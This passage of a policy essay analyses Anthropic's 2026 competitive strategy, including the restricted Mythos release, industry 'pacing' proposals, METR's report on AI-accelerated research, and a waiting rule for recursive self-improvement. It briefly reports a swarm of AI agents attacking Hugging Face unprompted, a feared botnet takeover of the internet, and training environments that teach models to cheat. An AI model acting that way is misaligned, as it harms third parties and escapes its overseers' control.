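However, the result depends on a small difference. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and may have been better in general. If Mythos Preview had scored even one point less than Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro would have overtaken it that spring, and Anthropic would have sacrificed a lead of only a few weeks. In April, Ramez Naam tried to convert Anthropic's internal results to Epoch's scale and put Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether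 this comparison meant much, though Mowshowitz thought it probably did.

The lead also varied by subject. In Anthropic's own results, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, against 57.7% for GPT-5.4. On problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, the scores were 97.6% and 95.2%. OpenAI also reportedly had an unreleased model close to launch, so Anthropic's lead was probably smaller over the models its rivals had already built than over the ones they were selling.

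Waiting didn't damage Anthropic's finances. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $47 billion by May, compared with $10 billion at the end of 2025. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion on 28 May, when it announced that it had raised $65 billion. The same day, it released Opus 4.8 and promised customers a Mythos-class model "in the coming weeks".

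Anthropic might have earned even more by selling Mythos in April. Suppose the model would have raised its revenue by 10%. At May's rate, nine weeks of extra sales would have been worth

$47 billion × 0.10 × 63/365 ≈ $0.8 billion.

That is slightly more than 1% of what Anthropic raised in May. The true loss may have been smaller, because the company was already struggling to meet demand and would have had to take chips from other paying customers to offer Mythos more widely. The $100 million in free usage was less than one day's revenue.

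The restricted preview may even have helped Anthropic raise money, since Nolan lists it among the sources of the company's momentum that spring. Tech Trenches goes further, arguing that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and financing events, but concedes that nobody can prove the company timed them. The pattern is weak evidence of a marketing strategy because Anthropic released a major model almost every month between April and July, so nearly any warning would have appeared close to a launch.

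### The first Claude and Mythos compared

| | First Claude, 2022–23 | Claude Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | A release might start a race | Attackers might use it to find and exploit software flaws |
| Who had access | At first, apparently only Anthropic's staff | Staff, about 50 partners from April, and about 150 more organisations from June |
| Internal use | Safety research | Everyday work across the company, including AI research |
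| Income earned meanwhile | None from products | Sales of other Claude models, at a rate of more than $47 billion a year by May |
| Condition for release | A smaller gap between Claude and the best public models | Safeguards against misuse |

The two conditions can lead to opposite decisions. In late April, GPT-5.5 brought the public frontier much closer to Mythos, which would have justified a release under the reasoning Anthropic had used for the first Claude. Anthropic waited another six weeks because a rival's progress did nothing to stop people misusing Mythos. But if its safeguards had been ready by 7 April, Anthropic would no longer have had its stated reason to wait, even though Mythos was further ahead of its rivals then than in June. Concern about misuse therefore restricts how a company releases a powerful model without limiting how far ahead of its rivals the model can be.

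Anthropic was also much more open about Mythos than it had been about the first Claude. It published benchmark results in which Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's and Google's best models on almost every test where it compared them. A company trying not to provoke its competitors would have had good reason to withhold those scores. Anthropic had to reveal something about the model's abilities to warn the world about cyberattacks, but it had little need to publish the model's mathematics scores. It also argued that Mythos was another reason for the US and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which is an argument for a race between countries.

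The restrictions also didn't stop Mythos from contributing to Anthropic's next models. Staff used it heavily in their daily work for more than three months before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The benefit seems to have been modest at first. Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. The company concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

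In October, Amodei described the lost lead as a sacrifice Anthropic had made for safety. He wrote that a lead was worth having because the race to the top works only if the company pursuing it is at the frontier. In 2022, the lead had been his reason for keeping Claude private.

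## Is Anthropic now slowing down?

Anthropic is developing AI more slowly than it could, but probably faster than it did a year ago. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model and was withholding new frontier models from general release. Less than four weeks earlier, METR, the research group that estimates models' time horizons, had reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

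Anthropic has also proposed stricter limits for the whole industry than it has accepted for itself. A proposal barely restricts a company until it becomes law, so what Anthropic does on its own is better evidence of whether it is slowing down.

### The first calls for a slowdown

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI models. It argued that, with enough computing power, this trend leads to recursive self-improvement, which it defined as a model designing and building its successor by itself. It wrote that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

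Scientific American reported that Anthropic planned to spend the following months working out with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Anthropic didn't offer to slow down alone, and five days later it released Claude Fable 5. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the June pledge as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because it applied only if every rival slowed down too.

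In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic endorsed. Pacing is milder than pausing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one reader who compared pausing to braking, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour. Another reader liked the idea but didn't know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

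### The September essay

Amodei used the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

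His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone is complying.

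Anthropic committed only to the first step, embedding evaluators. These evaluators don't slow a company down, but without them it would have trouble proving that it had slowed down.

Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the uses he had in mind: running operations better, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. He didn't think a slowdown would have helped in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers much about the dangers, and he compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

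Rival companies welcomed the call. Altman promised to admit evaluators on similar terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also backed the call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, public releases could slow while companies keep developing more advanced AI at the same pace.

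Governments were less keen. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. By late November Amodei could point to some progress. The White House had backed similar evaluators in a voluntary accord with the industry, and the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

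### The law Amodei wants

In Part 2, Amodei set out five principles for US legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe the principles in detail.

| Principle | Proposed for every frontier company | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
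| Risk assessment | Required before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release; companies must disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block unacceptable ones | Works voluntarily with METR and with British and US government testers |
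| Embedded evaluators | Required | Has started |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | An experimental wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Regulators can block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Has delayed pretraining and some releases by its own choice |

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei distinguished AI that assists human researchers from full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the latter "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thought AI could not yet improve itself without humans but might be able to in the near future.

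Suppose a company finishes a much more capable model on 1 March. Its staff could use the model for safety and security research immediately. Until at least 30 April, or 30 May under the longer wait, they would have to keep using the previous model for work on making later models more capable. The delay would give people time to study the new model's behaviour before it influenced its successor. Amodei compared the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control.

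His fifth principle is vaguer. Amodei prefers to limit models' capability, whereas some proposals would cap the computing power that companies can use. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model that exceeded one until its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds, so nobody can tell whether the rule would have stopped any existing model.

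He also wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been asking Congress for much less. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company had been promoting privately would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety.

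After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state law. Part 2 may therefore reflect a real change of position, but the company has not offered bill text or a sponsor for the speed limit. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever Amodei's essays say. The company's next draft bill will be better evidence of its position than another essay.

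### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic first slowed some of its own work in the summer of 2026, when it paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, and badly designed ones can teach it to cheat. The pause was partial, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after the post.

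The pretraining delay is a bigger step. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He wanted time to make the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) harder to steal, and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that there had been no security incident or credible concern about one.

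Anthropic also moved several dozen technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work. More than 100 others are following, including leaders of capabilities research. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on separate groups of chips that few people can access.

These changes may slow capabilities research for longer than the delay does, because people who change teams in November will probably not all return in January. They also make it more likely that the delay has a purpose beyond publicity.

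Smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic can presumably also keep improving the models it has already pretrained, and much of a modern model's skill comes from these later stages of training.

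The hold on general release has a different purpose, which is to give Anthropic time to get better at detecting misuse before general customers get new frontier models. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos for a similar reason. The hold slows the advance of publicly available models and may reduce revenue, but staff can still use the new models. It also began after Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November, so customers already had a recent model.

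Amodei presented all these voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic has therefore avoided repeating the mistake of its 2023 pause pledge, which it later withdrew, but it could also end the measures at any time without breaking its word.

### How much difference would 14 days make?

Under its own rule, Anthropic must wait 14 days before doing capabilities research with a newly trained model that "advances the frontier." That is much longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic gave Mythos before staff began using it widely.

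The 14-day wait is short compared with the gaps between Anthropic's record-setting releases. Opus 4.6, which set a record in only one edition of Epoch's index, came out in February. Fable 5 followed 124 days later, and Fable 5.1 came 84 days after that. The wait is 11% of the first gap and 17% of the second. A 90-day wait would have been longer than the gap between the two Fable models.

However, the rule applies when Anthropic finishes training a model, and the company finishes models more often than it releases record-setting ones. METR learned of three unreleased models: one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. If a company finishes a better model every six weeks, a 14-day wait keeps its researchers one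 model behind for a third of the time. A 90-day wait would always keep them at least two models behind.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much waiting before using new models would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

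Their result depends on the forecasting model's very uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research. Still, it reveals a gap in Amodei's case. He argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day waiting period would provide only about a third of a year. An agency would have to extend the wait several times, or his other principles would have to provide most of the delay.

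The wait could still be useful, regardless of how much it slows progress. If a new model is subtly misaligned, two weeks of tests might expose the problem before the model writes code or designs training tasks for its successor. That benefit depends on how good the tests are.

### METR's report

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

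They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible.

The main evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

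METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered this figure very uncertain. Most of the help came from models assisting human researchers, but there were some signs that models working alone would soon contribute more. METR was confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of Anthropic increasing its training compute more quickly than before.

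Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into answering them. Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up less than its employees, because a programmer who finishes a week's code in a morning may still have to wait days for an experiment to run.

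METR also explained how its main estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Progress could also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

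Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. Results from internal models make that argument much harder to defend. The best evidence that Anthropic has accelerated therefore comes from its internal models, which almost nobody outside the company can test.

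#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR said that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, including an analysis of what might slow progress, and that readers would have to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

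He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic gave the same reason in 2023 for generally not publishing capabilities research, so the company probably didn't invent it to justify these redactions. But the redactions also protect its lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a rival.

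#### Has progress doubled because of AI?

In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. This finding is more consistent with METR's report than it first appears.

Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5 and of 1.7 times in its card for Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 times because it added newer results from models that Anthropic had not yet released.

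The two findings also answer different questions. METR's headline figure covers acceleration from any cause, while Anthropic was asking about acceleration caused by AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on its own it would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times the earlier rate, which is less than double. At the ends of the confidence interval for the benchmark scores, the same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4. The evidence is therefore consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, and also with it having fallen well short.

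This matters because the promises about delay in the Responsible Scaling Policy can depend on whether progress has doubled and whether automated research is plausibly the cause. The word "plausibly" sets a lower standard of proof than the calculation above. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of where it stands.

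Cotra's reading is reasonable, since a speed-up of 1.9 times is very close to a doubling and METR attributes most of it to AI. But the interval is wide enough that Anthropic could defend either answer. Because Anthropic wants governments to set capability thresholds, it should be willing to explain how it applies its own.

#### Setting the delay against the acceleration

METR finished its work before the pretraining delay took effect, so its report can't show whether Anthropic has slowed since. But it does help to put the delay in proportion. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a year of work produces about 47 weeks of extra progress by the old standard. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the company would lose

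6 × 1.9 ≈ 11 weeks

of progress by the same standard, or about a quarter of that gain. The true loss is probably smaller because other research is continuing. Unless Anthropic extends the delay considerably, it will probably still be moving faster than it was in 2025.

The delay could still set Anthropic back, even if it has little effect on the overall pace of AI. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also almost as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, so the delay could make Anthropic miss a turn in the lead.

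### Can outsiders trust the delay?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. As with the first Claude, outsiders can't tell a cautious delay from an ordinary one. The waiting rule is just as hard to check. Amodei didn't say that anyone would monitor the 14 days, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

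Anthropic disclosed the delay in its public prospectus on 26 October, which is the best reply to the first objection. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The prospectus shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for Amodei's essay, though it doesn't prove that the run would otherwise have started on time.

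Embedded evaluators with employee-like access could check the rest by comparing the date when a model finished training with records of the jobs that later used it. Anthropic could publish their findings without revealing research secrets. Until it does, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to follow the 14-day rule, and Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

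### Was the announcement timed for investors?

Amodei published Part 2 eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the announcement doesn't seem to have frightened investors.

The rise is poor evidence of a marketing plan, though. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors may also have liked another part of the essay, where Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had made this faster. Mynavi News reported that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

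The earlier disclosure also weakens the suspicion that Anthropic hid bad news until it had investors' money, because anyone who read the risk factors before buying could have known about the delay. On 30 November, Anthropic presented the same delay as an example for the industry instead of a risk to investors.

Karpf (2026) raised a broader objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* after the first essay. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself. In Part 2, Amodei partly answers this objection by asking for binding rules and for regulators who could stop Anthropic too, though his answer would be stronger if the company's lobbying matched it.

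### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of wanting regulation that keeps out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. He was probably right, but sincere people can still propose rules that happen to benefit them.

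Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, renewed the charge after Part 2. He argued that if frontier companies were regulated, they could afford enough lawyers to write the rules themselves and keep others out. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and could easily pay for audits and evaluators, which would be more of a burden for a smaller company trying to reach the frontier.

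Small start-ups would probably be exempt. Anthropic published a framework in June whose duties apply only to developers above certain thresholds. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists these as training models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and having either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The rules would therefore affect a well-funded challenger, such as xAI when it was catching up in 2024, but not a company with 20 staff.

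A waiting period could hurt the leading company most. In Anthropic's version, only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, so a company that is catching up could use its new model immediately. If Congress copied that feature, the rule would shrink the leader's advantage. That advantage would be safer if every company near the frontier had to wait.

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei wrote a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to block it. That is a serious concern, but the US government has already used this kind of power, forcing one of Anthropic's models off the market with a letter. Amodei wants regulators to follow clear procedures when they block a model, which could make their decisions easier to challenge.

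### What if rivals don't slow down?

Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had supported Amodei's September essay, but that evidently didn't mean an immediate halt to releases.

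OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Part 2. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. According to Tech Trenches, the proposal included no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body. Diario TI adds that it relied on standards agreed between companies and gave government no specific role.

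This fits Amodei's argument for a law, which is that voluntary restraint is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. The models Google released that autumn must have been in development before September, so they are weak evidence of whether Google will slow down later. Its training schedule for 2027 would be better evidence, but Google has no duty to publish it.

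If Google and OpenAI keep their pace, Anthropic's delay may still make its next model safer and harder to steal, but it would do little to slow the frontier, because another company would probably advance it in the meantime.

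## Why did the stance change?

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that rivals would advance the frontier whatever Anthropic did, and this belief is central to their account of why its stance changed. Others say that the stance drifted gradually, that the founders planned to lead from the start, or that the stance never really changed.

| Explanation | Mechanism | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
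| Changed circumstances | ChatGPT started the race that Anthropic wanted to avoid, and a company near the front could still improve its rivals' behaviour | A fairly sudden, openly explained change around early 2023; rivals copying Anthropic's safety practices |
| Drift | Competition rewards many small relaxations, each reasonable at the time | Slow movement in one direction that nobody decided on |
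| A plan to lead | The founders always wanted the best models, and talk of restraint won them support | Early plans to lead; restraint only where it cost little |
| A constant aim | The founders wanted to study strong models and influence the industry, and only their tactics and wording changed | The same stated purpose throughout; insiders who noticed no reversal |

More than one of these can be true.

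### Changed circumstances

In a statement quoted by the legal site Lawfare, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. ChatGPT made it much easier to believe that powerful AI was coming regardless. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that ChatGPT had been a "starting gun" for Chinese developers too.

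The timing fits, since within a year of ChatGPT's launch Anthropic had released Claude and Amodei had begun talking about staying on the frontier. Once rivals were selling chatbots, withholding a similar one did little to prevent a race, so Anthropic had a good reason to catch up. But that didn't justify overtaking everyone, which its pitch deck seemed to promise about three months after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic also explained only why it released one model, though a company responding to new facts could easily have explained its whole change of policy.

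Amodei has kept to the same assumption since. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz's review of a January 2026 essay, criticised him for saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless. Common Dreams reported that in November Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if others would carry on anyway, the argument for keeping a careful company at the frontier would still apply after Anthropic concluded that AI couldn't be built safely.

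### The race to the top

Anthropic's reason for staying near the front is the race to the top. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes it as showing "by example that responsible practices are possible", and using market-like forces to spread them. It is supposed to work like this:

1. Anthropic adopts a practice that costs it something, such as a published safety policy.
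2. It continues to compete successfully, so rivals can see that they could afford the practice too.
3. Some job candidates choose Anthropic because of the practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure.
4. Rivals adopt the practice to stop losing people.
5. Once the practice is common, governments find it easier to require.

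Amodei says that after a few candidates have done this, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but says that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much candidates care.

The best evidence for the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic announcing the policy. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have now done so, and says that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In September 2026, OpenAI also matched Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators.

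Anthropic's example was one cause among several. Karnofsky and METR were already promoting scaling policies in 2023, and the British government was asking companies for safety policies before its summit that autumn. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. OpenAI made its pledge on evaluators soon after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it had other reasons to look careful. Anthropic probably sped up both changes, but nobody can say by how much.

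Neither success required Anthropic to be ahead. When it published its policy in September 2023, its best model trailed GPT-4 by more than a year of progress at the pace of the time. OpenAI had retaken the lead nine days before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. The race to the top is therefore a decent argument for being a serious competitor, but not for releasing models more capable than anyone else's.

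### Did rivals copy the weaker rules too?

Rivals that imitate Anthropic's stricter rules may also imitate its looser ones. GovAI worried that other companies would use the 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the public reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* states this concern more bluntly: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Karnofsky, by contrast, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he hoped others would make similar changes, because he considered them improvements.

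There is no good evidence yet on whether the rewrite led any company to loosen its framework. An earlier change to Anthropic's policy may have had that effect. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the policy's escape clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025.

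OpenAI may have reached the idea independently, since every company in a race has a reason to want such a clause. But the same doubt applies to the original frameworks. Anthropic can't claim to have influenced its rivals only when they adopt its good ideas.

### Drift under competition

Some researchers predicted that competition would make careful companies less careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how rivals could keep matching each other's cuts to safety spending until even the winner barely benefits. In June 2023, three months before Anthropic's first scaling policy, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warned that "even the companies that want to take more care" would likely follow their competitors.

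In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how an organisation can become less safe without anyone deciding that it should. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it can no longer operate safely if it crosses the third.

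Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs so they aren't overloaded. Both pressures push the organisation towards the safety boundary. The pressure in the other direction is weaker because a smaller safety margin usually has no visible effect until there is an accident.

The movement happens in small steps. People keep trying slightly different ways of working, and the methods that save money or effort become normal. If there are several layers of protection, each group can relax its own without noticing that others have done the same. Rasmussen thought this was how disasters came about, such as the one at Zeebrugge in 1987, when a ferry capsized after leaving port with its bow doors open.

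Suppose that each change uses up only 5% of the remaining safety margin. Few people would object to any one of them, but after 14 changes the fraction left is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49,

so more than half of the margin has gone.

#### Applying the model to Anthropic

Nobody appears to have published an application of Rasmussen's model to Anthropic, so the one here is new and untested.

Anthropic is certainly under pressure from costs, because it needs revenue from new models to pay for its computing contracts.

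Amodei described the pressure of work in *Dario Amodei*, a second interview with Dwarkesh Patel, in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from almost nothing at the start of 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. With 2,500 staff, he found it hard to stay directly involved in training and launching models. He worried that some critical decision would reach him as a half-page memo from a colleague, with two minutes to choose, on a day when he had 30 other decisions to make.

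The scaling policy also changed in small steps. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records a series of revisions after the first version of September 2023. Several loosened a rule, each for a reason that made sense on its own.

Competitive pressure may even have affected how Anthropic judged danger. GovAI explains that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because the declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". His admission is the best inside evidence for drift because he was defending the company.

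*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a related idea by having participants choose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain the results.

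Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern loosely. It held back the first Claude and Mythos when it believed it was ahead, and loosened parts of its scaling policy in 2025 when its released models were trailing. The pretraining delay fits less well, because Google had just passed Anthropic on one of the main indexes. A simplified game also can't show how a company with thousands of staff will behave.

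The application has other weaknesses. Engineers can often measure how close a chemical plant is to its safe limits, but nobody knows where those limits are for AI, so we can't say how much closer to them Anthropic has moved. Leading the field also isn't unsafe in itself if the leader has good safeguards.

The biggest change was also a large step, and people noticed it. Karnofsky had argued for rewriting the scaling policy for about a year and defended the result in public. In late 2026 Anthropic moved in the opposite direction by delaying a training run. Rasmussen allowed for deliberate efforts to push back, such as safety campaigns, but a model that can explain movement in either direction is hard to refute. Drift is a fairly good explanation of the minor revisions but a poor one of Anthropic's decision to compete in the first place.

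### A plan to lead from the start

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that Anthropic's founders were speeding up AI before the company existed. Several of them worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led that work. Ellen relies on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, who found that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips was considered a lot.

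One of the people who left with Amodei told Hao that the rising cost of training had put them "on a clock" if they wanted to found a competitor. This suggests they meant to build frontier models from the beginning.

Ellen also challenges the idea that powerful AI was coming regardless. According to Hao, other companies didn't commit huge sums to scaling until after ChatGPT. If so, the founders helped start the race that Anthropic later gave as its reason for joining in. But Google's researchers were already asking for larger models after GPT-3, so someone else might have started the race a little later. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but no one can test this.

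Ellen mainly criticises what the founders did. He thinks Amodei probably doesn't see himself as reckless, and he concedes that Anthropic's releases up to late 2024 were not major advances. Mikhail Samin focuses mainly on honesty, arguing that Anthropic's leaders gave assurances and broke them. But he also says the company drifted towards racing, and that it is unclear whether all of its leaders ever believed in the original vision. His evidence is a reason to distrust Anthropic's statements, but it would also fit a sincere change of mind.

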